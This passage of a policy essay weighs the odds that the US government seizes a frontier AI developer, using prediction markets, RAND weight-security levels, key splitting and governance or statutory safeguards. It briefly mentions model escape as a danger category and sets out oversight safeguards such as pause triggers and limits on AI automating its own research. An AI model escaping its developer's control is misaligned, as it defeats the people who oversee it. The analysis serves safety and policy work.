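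"Any other frontier firm" is also a broad category. It covers developers of models that have over a trillion parameters and took more than 10^24 computing operations and $10 million to train. The operations threshold is one-hundredth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

In the same month, Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* gave a 23 per cent chance that the federal government would assume "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before 2029. That wording is looser than the hard test, so the probability should be higher after allowing for the earlier deadline. It was far lower, which suggests that nine traders' opinions may mean little.

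The questions about single companies have more detailed rules. The OpenAI question requires the US government to have dominant managerial authority over the company or its major technologies, but the listed examples are much broader. It would count if an agency seized or directly copied a frontier model, even if it left the company alone. So would a forced shutdown, or credible reports that officials were consistently pressuring the chief executive into major decisions. An FBI raid or an ordinary contract would not. The question's definition of the US government includes state governments, so action by California could in theory count.

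Unlike most other definitions, these rules cover theft of the weights by the developer's own government. They also make the June 2026 order against Anthropic a borderline case. The order took two of the company's major technologies offline, which looks like an exercise of authority over them, but Anthropic stayed in business.

The OpenAI question stood at 37 per cent in November 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay on government control of AI had pushed it up by 15 points. By February 2026 it had fallen to 21 per cent on Manifold. At the yearly rate implied by the 2024 figure, the shorter time remaining would have lowered it to about 30 per cent, so roughly nine points of the fall came from traders lowering their expectations.

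Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* uses the same rules and stood at 23 per cent in April 2026. One trader was offering to bet 3,000 mana against a takeover at 25 per cent, more than the total bet on the question until then. The price could not rise above 25 per cent until other traders had accepted the whole offer.

Another Manifold question, on whether the government will functionally seize control of Anthropic by the end of 2027, stood at 14 per cent. It uses the board test applied earlier to Halden, and its market was even smaller, with four traders and 150 mana.

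### Betting on public shares

Traders have also bet on whether the government will buy or receive shares in AI developers, and these odds can move quickly. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026) reports that the odds for Anthropic fell from 26 to 16 per cent over three days, even though the company had been deepening its work with the Energy Department. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) reports that the odds for OpenAI rose from 18 to 64 per cent over three days in June. President Trump had just praised the idea of public stakes, and Senator Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each proposed a way to create them, but none of this had become law.

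The deadline is 31 December 2026, and in early December no frontier developer had publicly agreed to give the government a stake. The June price of 64 per cent now looks much too high, although one miss proves little, because events with that probability should fail to happen about a third of the time. Still, the episode suggests that traders react strongly to what politicians say and allow too little for the months of negotiation that would follow.

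Even a correct forecast here would reveal little about seizure, because a small stake brings little control.

### Converting the forecasts to yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as hazard rates. If the hazard is constant, a probability *P* over *n* years implies a yearly rate of

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Metaculus's 20 per cent works out to about 6 per cent a year (1 − 0.8^(1/3.5)) over the three and a half years from the question's opening to its deadline, or 7 per cent a year over the roughly three years that remained in late 2025. By June 2026 the forecast was 23 per cent with only two and a half years left, or about 10 per cent a year. The implied yearly risk had therefore risen by around half, though the forecast itself had risen by just three points. Kalshi's 40 per cent over a little under 3.6 years comes to about 13 per cent a year.

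| Question | Probability | Deadline | Test | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, any US AI company or project | 23%, June 2026 | End of 2028 | Control | 10% |
| Kalshi, any private AI company or project | 40%, June 2026 | End of 2029 | Operational control | 13% |
| Manifold, any frontier developer, soft | 78%, September 2025 | End of 2029 | Conditions in two of three categories | 30% |
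| Manifold, any frontier developer, hard | 47%, September 2025 | End of 2029 | Majority ownership or comprehensive control | 14% |
| Manifold, major AI laboratory | 23%, September 2025 | End of 2028 | Ownership or control | 8% |
| Manifold, OpenAI | 21%, February 2026 | End of 2029 | Dominant managerial authority | 6% |
| Manifold, Anthropic | 23%, April 2026 | End of 2029 | Dominant managerial authority | 7% |
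| Manifold, Anthropic | 14%, April 2026 | End of 2027 | Power to override the board | 8% |
| Metaculus, veto on deployment | 10%, June 2025 | End of 2027 | Formal veto power | 4% |

Apart from the soft test, all of these rates lie between 4 and 14 per cent a year, a much narrower spread than in the original figures. This is not strong evidence of agreement, because many of these people read each other's forecasts.

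In June 2026 Kalshi's figure was 17 points above Metaculus's 23 per cent. Kalshi's deadline is a year later, and extending Metaculus's yearly rate to cover that year raises its figure to 31 per cent, which accounts for about eight of the 17 points. For the later deadline to explain the whole gap, the risk in 2029 alone would have to be 22 per cent, more than twice the yearly rate before it. The risk could be that high, because AI will be more powerful by then and a new president will take office that January, but the few people trading the Kalshi contract probably had not worked this out.

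Thin trading is a better explanation for the remaining nine points than differences in wording. Wording could matter that much, given how far apart the soft and hard tests are on Manifold, but "operational control" seems, if anything, narrower than "control", which should make Kalshi's figure the lower one. Metaculus's estimate deserves more weight because it comes from over a hundred people and no single bet can move it far.

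The constant rate is only a convenience for comparing forecasts, since seizures cluster in wars and emergencies.

### What does a clean record imply?

No government is publicly known to have taken ownership or full control of a frontier developer. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. If an event has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the rule gives (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) as the chance that it happens in the next trial. The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every possible probability of the event was equally likely.

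If an event has not happened in *n* years, the same assumption gives a chance of *k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1) that it happens at least once in the next *k* years. This chance depends heavily on when the count starts. The table applies the formula to the three years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029.

| First year counted | Years without a takeover | Chance of one by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
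| 1953, after Truman's steel seizure | 74 | 4% |
| 2016, the first full year of OpenAI's existence | 11 | 20% |
| 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a political issue | 4 | 38% |

All three starting points are defensible. The long record covers a period in which presidents stopped seizing American plants by order, but there was no frontier AI to seize for most of it. The short record covers only the years when officials had a serious reason to want a developer, but four years is so little data that the result depends mainly on the starting assumption of Laplace's rule. With no data, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of a takeover in the first year, which nobody would have believed about OpenAI in 2016.

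The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year. The absence of a takeover in 2017, when AI models could barely write a paragraph, therefore counts as much as the absence of one in 2025. If models keep becoming more useful to armies, the early years should count for less, and the true risk could be rising while the formula's estimate falls with each year that passes without a takeover.

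None of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's 35 historical innovations was a case of nationalization. Laplace's rule therefore gives a chance of 1 in 37, or about 3 per cent, for the next innovation, which is close to the participants' 4 per cent. Both numbers describe a takeover in the middle of development, so their agreement does not support a low estimate for seizure of a finished model.

A strict definition of seizure would exclude the 18-day halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026, leaving no events in the four years since the start of 2023. If the halt counts, there has been one event, and the same method gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one more by the end of 2029, compared with 38 per cent if it does not.

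## What would physical and information security change?

Developers and governments can change the risk of a takeover, for example by making models harder to steal. Better security mainly protects against rivals. A developer's home state can order the developer to let its officials in, and some kinds of security would make it easier for that state to take over.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of how well developers protect their models use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker it should stop.

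| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; more than one person approves sensitive steps |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output; encryption in use; vetting of investors |
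| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Each security level includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL5, hardware and software come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier, executives get personal protection, and there is no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key. An attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND exempts models that serve customers from full isolation because protecting them to the same standard needs more research.

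RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL5 rating would therefore show that a developer had taken a long list of precautions, but not how likely they were to work.

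### Where developers stand

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections for its weights, meant to stop non-state attackers. Around the same time, a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a practice that would fail even SL2.

In August 2026, Anthropic similarly aimed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document. Anthropic did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using previously unknown software flaws, and wrote that no other frontier developer could either. That April, contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model for about two weeks, though they never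 gained access to its weights.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but SL3 should stop insiders, and Anthropic's own document leaves out sophisticated insiders, so "just below SL3" is probably about right.

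Anthropic thinks AI developers need better security. Its February 2026 policy recommends SL4 for all developers, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the first requirements for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. They started with items such as buildings and chips because these take developers the longest to add. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

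The main case under discussion is a developer close to automating its own research. Anthropic's safety roadmap suggests that the company's AI could do the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype for doing its main work under extreme security, but had put little effort into the matching physical protection. It now has a list of improvements, including guarding its data centres better, and aims to finish most by July 2027.

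### Sites, copies and keys

A site that met the SL5 draft would resemble the rooms where American officials read top-secret intelligence. It would normally have no windows, and every entrance would have two interlocking doors. Metal shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which spies can sometimes recover data. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified sites. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the standards agency NIST has published a draft analysis of such gaps in response to the Trump administration's call for high-security AI data centres.

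A well-secured site would keep out burglars and most spies. But private guards cannot prevent a "military takeover", which is one of the 38 threats RAND lists, and they could not lawfully keep out the host country's police.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes theft harder. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical.

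The experts also argued about capping the amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. A cap of about 63 kilobytes a second would make a two-terabyte model take a year to leak (2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds). That is roughly 10,000 English words a second, which might be plenty for a research team. But a public service with 100 million users who each read 1,000 words a day sends out more than a million words a second. It would need over 100 capped sites, each with another copy of the weights to guard. A developer can therefore protect a model much better before release than afterwards.

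Encryption helps most in foreign data centres. A computer normally has to decrypt weights before using them, so whoever controls the machine can copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that does the calculation, so a host that seized the building would get the hardware but not the model. Current chips do not fully achieve this. A host state holding the building would have plenty of time to tamper with the hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial designs do not try to stop attackers who can do so. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of the protection.

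Encryption also looked less secure by December 2026. The NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies moved their own security upgrade up to 2027 from several years out. Spies can store encrypted model weights until they can decrypt them, but by then the weights will be old and not worth much. The discoveries are more dangerous for the keys and logins that protect the current model.

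A developer can also split a key among several people. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. With a curve instead of a line, the developer can require three or more holders to agree.

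If the key that unlocks a model is split among several people, a rival has to corrupt several of them. A host state that captures the model cannot force the holders to unlock it if they all live elsewhere. Splitting the key gives little protection against the company's home state, which can order the company to produce the key and summon any holder who lives there.

### People, places and evacuation

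Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers. The lowest tier gets basic checks, the top two go through verified interviews, and only the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. These checks matter because a developer cannot lock know-how in one room. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal know-how and notes that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

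Travel rules would protect researchers' know-how. Americans with security clearances generally have to report private foreign trips in advance, and a developer could ask for similar notice or ban staff from taking work laptops to some countries. A rival would then gain less by detaining a travelling researcher. If the rules are too strict, though, researchers may resign and take their know-how to a competitor.

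Building data centres at home removes the risk that a foreign host government will seize them, but concentrating all compute there puts all of it within the home state's reach. Building in a close ally makes a hostile host less likely, although a friendly government can still take control of a foreign-owned plant in a day, as Britain did with its steel law. Spreading compute over several allies gives each one less leverage over the developer but leaves more sites to guard.

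Some assets are much easier to evacuate than others. France could evacuate its heavy water in 1940 because it had only 185 kg. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and uses around 150 kilowatts including cooling. The 200 megawatts of data centre finished in Abu Dhabi is therefore enough for about 1,300 of these racks, which would weigh about 1,800 tonnes, too much to fly out in a crisis. A realistic plan would evacuate the staff, delete the local copy of the weights and leave the chips behind.

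A plan to move assets out of the home state would be much riskier for the developer, because it could provoke the same reaction as at Nexperia.

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure. "Odds" means the chance that a state acts, and "payoff" means what it gains if it does.

| Measure | Rival state | Host state | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded and shielded sites | Lowers odds of theft and raids | Little effect | Little effect with private guards; raises odds with government ones |
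| Fewer copies of weights | Lowers odds of theft; raises payoff of sabotage | Lowers payoff if no copy is there | Slightly raises payoff, since officials can secure every copy |
| Encryption in use | Lowers odds of theft | Lowers payoff, though the chips stay useful | Little effect |
| Split keys | Lowers odds of theft | Lowers payoff if the holders live elsewhere | Causes delay, but little else |
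| Vetting and travel rules | Lowers odds of recruitment and detention | Lowers payoff of detaining visitors | Raises odds if the government runs them |
| Data centres at home or in allied states | Lowers odds of attack | Removes the host, or lowers odds | Raises payoff if at home |
| Plans to evacuate or disable equipment | Lowers payoff of capture; may raise odds of a strike | Lowers payoff; may make the host act sooner | Raises odds if officials fear losing the asset |

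These security measures don't stop a rival from learning from a model's answers. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means collecting an American model's outputs and training another model on them. Anthropic's defences include rewriting some of the reasoning that users can see, but the company described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. It also expects that preventing distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

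### Why a lawful order is different

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power domestically.

Even a perfect SL5 site would do little to stop a valid order from its home state. If Halden, the hypothetical developer, had such a site, two trusted employees would have to approve any removal of the weights. If the state ordered Halden to hand over the model, Halden's directors would tell those employees to approve the removal, and the system would release the weights as designed.

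Security can still help when the legality of the order is in doubt. If copying the weights required several people and a written record, neither a frightened employee nor a chief executive under private pressure could send them to the Pentagon alone in half an hour. A judge would have more time to hear the case before the weights were handed over.

Security that depends on the government is more of a problem. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, and ask whether any private system would be enough. If none is, officials would decide who could work on the best models, and could end a researcher's work on them by withdrawing a clearance, as they did to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1950. If the government also supplied the guards, it would control who could enter the site during a dispute. The draft avoids some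 of this by letting the developer's security chief approve the site and replacing official clearances with private ones.

Government security could also make a takeover less damaging, and therefore more attractive. When Halden cooperated in the earlier invented example, the state got $250 billion by contract but only $130 billion from a takeover that destroyed 30 per cent of Halden's value.

Several years of government clearances might reduce the expected loss from a takeover, because researchers who objected to official control would already have left and the rest would be used to it. If the loss fell to 15 per cent, a takeover would leave $265 billion, slightly more than the contract is worth. But officials on site might also get more out of Halden without owning it. If that raised the contract's value to $300 billion, the contract would again be the better choice. Government security therefore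 makes a takeover easier, but it does not always give the state a reason to want one.

### Poor security as a reason to step in

Weak security could give the government a stronger reason to take over AI developers. War on the Rocks (2025) compares advanced AI laboratories with private nuclear facilities and argues that companies cannot defend them alone against a determined state. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and that the government should require them to.

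Airport security is a useful precedent because the US government took it over while leaving the airlines in private hands. Before the September 2001 attacks, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. Two months after the attacks, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, which had its own screeners at more than 400 airports within a year.

The theft of a frontier model might similarly lead the government to take over security at AI developers, but this would be more intrusive than taking over airport screening. Airport screeners don't decide where an airline flies, whereas an agency that controlled who could enter a laboratory, what code could run there and which files could leave would have a say in most of the developer's research.

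The reply is a convincing argument for better security but a much weaker one for government guards. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA work with developers and data centres, voluntarily, to detect threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level, and IFP, the think tank that published it, would have the NSA share its techniques for auditing software. With this kind of help, the company still controls physical and digital access. A developer that used it to reach SL4 before a major theft would weaken the case for a takeover without making one much easier. After a theft, the developer might not be able to choose what help it received.

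### Switching off Taiwan's chip machines

Denial means making an asset useless to whoever captures it, and the best-known modern example is at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The most advanced machines there print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded. Even without a remote shutdown, a captor would struggle to keep them running, because they need ASML's spare parts and regular servicing. The main effect of the remote switch is that the machines would stop working immediately instead of breaking down slowly.

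The ability to disable ASML's machines remotely lowers what China could gain from capturing TSMC's factories, but it probably does little to deter an invasion, because China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC. In 2021 the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan go further and threaten to destroy the factories. Destroying them would hurt China's economy, but it would also ruin Taiwan's main industry, so China might not believe the threat. A threat to disable the machines remotely is more believable because ASML could presumably restore them later.

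The threat of demolition failed to protect the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. In January 1942 Japanese forces threatened to kill the Dutch at Balikpapan, in Borneo, if they destroyed the oil installations. The Dutch destroyed them anyway, and the Japanese later murdered about 80 Europeans there. In February Japanese paratroops landed near the refineries at Palembang, on Sumatra, to seize them before anyone could blow them up, and captured one largely intact. By 1943 the region was producing about three-quarters as much oil as in 1940. Japan wanted the oil too badly to be deterred, and the threat of demolition gave it a reason to attack by surprise.

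A captor would find advanced chip machines much harder to repair than oil wells, so denying a captor working equipment should be more effective in Taiwan. But this discourages only a state that wants to use what it captures. Iran gained from its strikes on data centres in the Gulf without capturing anything, and a rival that feared a developer's next model would welcome the developer disabling its own chips. A rival that knows it cannot capture a site in working order also has less reason to spare the site in a war.

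Remote switches also make chips harder to sell. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had hidden tracking and shutdown functions. A Gulf government would have the same worry about a data centre that Washington could turn off, and might buy Chinese chips instead.

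## What would governance arrangements change?

Security measures do little to stop a developer's home state from taking it over. Governance arrangements may do more, because they can change the downsides of a takeover for the state and how much the state can get without one.

### Company structures

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's business has the same legal form, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse a lucrative military contract with less risk of losing a shareholder lawsuit. The advantage is small because, as Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), American company law already lets ordinary boards consider much besides immediate profit.

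Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trust holds a special class of share and chooses a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. A government that acquired even half of the ordinary votes would then be unable to pick most of the directors. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement, so a government that took nearly all the shares could abolish it.

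Neither structure helps against an order to the company, which must obey no matter who chose its directors. The wartime seizures suggest that entrenched owners affect how a takeover goes more than whether it happens. The board of Air Associates gave in to the War Department and soon got its factory back. The owner-managers of S. A. Woods held out and lost their factory for three years. Anthropic is more like S. A. Woods because its founders hold special shares.

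A charitable structure can also give state governments a say in how a developer restructures. Because a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its 2025 restructuring, and they obtained commitments on safety and oversight in return.

### Access agreed in advance

A developer can make seizure less attractive by agreeing beforehand on what the state will get in an emergency. American airlines have had such an agreement with the military since the 1950s. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, they promise aircraft for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the government's peacetime transport business. The Pentagon has called up the fleet for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, which used 18 airliners. The airlines' own crews fly the planes, and the government pays for the flights.

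An AI version would have to specify who can declare an emergency, how long it lasts, and what the developer then supplies, such as reserved computing time, engineers, or a model with fewer restrictions. The model weights could stay where they are. A written procedure would settle any exceptions to the developer's limits in advance, unlike the real-time calls that Anthropic reportedly proposed to the Pentagon.

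In the invented Halden example, when the company refused most government work, seizure paid off for the state unless it destroyed more than 39 per cent of the company's value. Suppose Halden signs an emergency agreement that excludes two military uses, and this raises what the state gets without seizure from $50 billion to $200 billion. Seizure then stops paying off once it destroys 22 per cent of the value (1 − 700 ÷ 900). The agreement removes most of the state's extra incentive to seize the company and lets Halden keep its two refusals.

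The airline precedent is limited because airlines don't object to carrying troops. Agreement is harder to reach when a government and a company disagree about what the product should be used for.

Bostrom suggests closer contact between government and developer if AI starts to improve faster than officials can write rules. The developer could meet regularly with a government task force, accept government representatives on site or answer to an oversight board. Arms makers such as Lockheed Martin already work this way and remain private, but they protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AI developer may have less political protection, because it employs few people relative to its value and voters may blame it for the jobs that AI eliminates.

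The agreements of 2026 were much looser. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Better audits might prevent an accident that would provoke a takeover, but they don't give the armed forces anything they might otherwise want to seize.

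### Who may block a model

The government halted Anthropic's models for 18 days using an export power that Congress had not written for this purpose. Congress could specify by statute who may block a model, on what grounds, and with what right of appeal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a law regulating frontier AI, and Stanton (2026) sets them out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a "well-defined administrative process".

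The last two principles would limit the pace of AI progress. A much stronger model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

Six weeks earlier Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and it would give the government much less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions for blocking a model:

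- the danger is foreseeable and imminent
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control

To suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim traces the bill to Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch". Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators,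 who could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

The draft bill might have blocked the June directive. If Anthropic described the problem accurately, Commerce could not have shown a court that a jailbreak exposing a few minor flaws posed an imminent billion-dollar danger. But the directive formally restricted access by foreigners and did not suspend the models, so the government could have argued that the bill did not apply. Neither proposal would have helped in February, when the Pentagon wanted to use a model rather than block one.

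A statute would still strengthen a developer's position in court. If Congress defined how to stop a dangerous model, a president who ignored the procedure would be in the same weak position as Truman in the steel case. But officials who believed a model was about to cause a disaster and could not meet the October draft's conditions in time would look for another power. The November proposal might therefore protect developers from takeover better than the October draft, even though it would let the government block more.

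Amodei's law would also make mild coercion more common. Under it, forecasters should expect more seizures if they count any compelled halt as a seizure, and fewer if they count only government ownership. Authority to stop training runs would satisfy about half of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project.

Officials would need enough staff to use such a law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which developers must submit models to the Commerce Department's testing centre but may release them if the centre misses a deadline. An understaffed centre would miss many deadlines, and officials might then discover a dangerous capability only after release, when an emergency order is the quickest remedy.

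Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, say they will regulate AI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). President Trump could veto it, and few people expect two-thirds of each house to vote to override him.

### Owners in many countries

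Bostrom's open global investment model would give more people a reason to oppose expropriation. One or more listed companies would develop AGI, and investors anywhere, including the governments of rival states, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. If it seized the companies anyway, politicians and rich Americans who owned shares would lose money. The companies would also keep some data centres and copies of their weights abroad, so that their home state could not seize everything.

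Bostrom also describes a technical defence. Several countries would each hold a key and use it to send regular signals to the American data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four signals, at least six countries would have to stop signalling to shut them down. American officials would surely regard this as a foreign off-switch for critical equipment, so installing it could provoke the takeover it was meant to prevent.

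BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on public sale on 19 November 2026. Pension funds and small investors can now lose money if the government seizes the company, and a court could use the shares' market price to set compensation.

History gives less support to the idea that foreign ownership would protect a developer. In the Second World War, the US government held on to foreign-owned companies far longer than to most American ones. Many of the owners came from enemy countries, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat an investor like a Norwegian pension fund. But Bostrom also wants investors from rival countries, and the wartime precedent is more relevant to them. Heavy foreign ownership would also strengthen the legal case for freezing a developer's property under IEEPA, the emergency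 powers law.

Foreign holding companies help owners claim compensation more than they prevent seizure. The main shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos held their shares through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. Russia still broke up Yukos in the 2000s, and most of it went to a state oil company. In 2014 a tribunal awarded the shareholders $50 billion under an international treaty, but Russia had not paid ten years later.

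Bostrom holds the view without great conviction and offers it mainly for comparison with other plans. One of these is to copy Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Member countries owned it and voted largely in proportion to their investment and use, though each also had one vote in a second body. The arrangement worked well enough to build a global network, although the Soviet Union set up a competitor.

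A treaty organisation would have better legal protection than a company. A 1945 US law shields the property of designated international organisations from search and confiscation, although the president can withdraw the protection by order. But such an organisation would be hard to create. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours an Intelsat-style project with a monopoly on developing AGI, partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. To create that monopoly, governments would have to buy, absorb or shut down the existing developers. Some owners would refuse, so governments might first have to use the kind of coercion that the project's legal structure would later prevent.

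### Could a developer leave?

Redwood Research argues that frontier developers probably cannot escape the US government by moving abroad. A developer would have to take its chips, staff, money and weights, because anything it left behind would give the government leverage over it. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so officials can forbid it. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. If the developer left its chips behind, it would have to buy new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software. Banks that do business in the United States would not risk handling its money.

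The president could block a company's exit without Congress, which makes this much easier than nationalizing the company. Redwood therefore expects exit controls to come before nationalization, if either comes. China's treatment of Manus fits this order, since Beijing blocked the company's exit without taking ownership.

The strongest reply is that a developer can spread out gradually before any crisis, and that researchers can leave without the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's models and eventually caught up. The engineers who left Yandex built a successful business renting out AI chips. The US government would have trouble stopping thousands of individual resignations. The Supreme Court did let the government revoke a former CIA officer's passport on national security grounds in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), but using that power on hundreds of engineers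 would be drastic.

The reply is mostly wrong about companies, though it is right about people. Anthropic's founders could raise American money and rent American computers, and the Yandex engineers could buy chips that Russia could not. Emigrants whom Washington wanted to stop would have neither advantage. Gradual dispersal has the same weakness, because data centres abroad still need American licences for advanced chips. The prospect of researchers resigning is therefore better protection than a threat to relocate. A government that thinks an asset is about to leave may act within a day, as Nexperia's owner found.

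### Limiting the damage

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* starts from the assumption that the US government has already taken control of AGI development, and proposes seven safeguards:

1. Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent safely.
2. Both engineers and leaders can trigger a pause, and each new stage requires evidence that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse a new training run.
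4. Auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
5. A geopolitical unit follows foreign projects and plans for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from within.
6. Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement, perhaps with controls built into chips.
7. The board limits how far AI may automate the project's own research.

The reporting rules are the most detailed part. Staff would report at fixed intervals, when a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Emergency reporting would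 be based on CRITIC, a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The board is the most important safeguard because warnings achieve little unless someone can act on them against the wishes of the project's leaders. It would be a much weaker safeguard if the president could dismiss its members at will.

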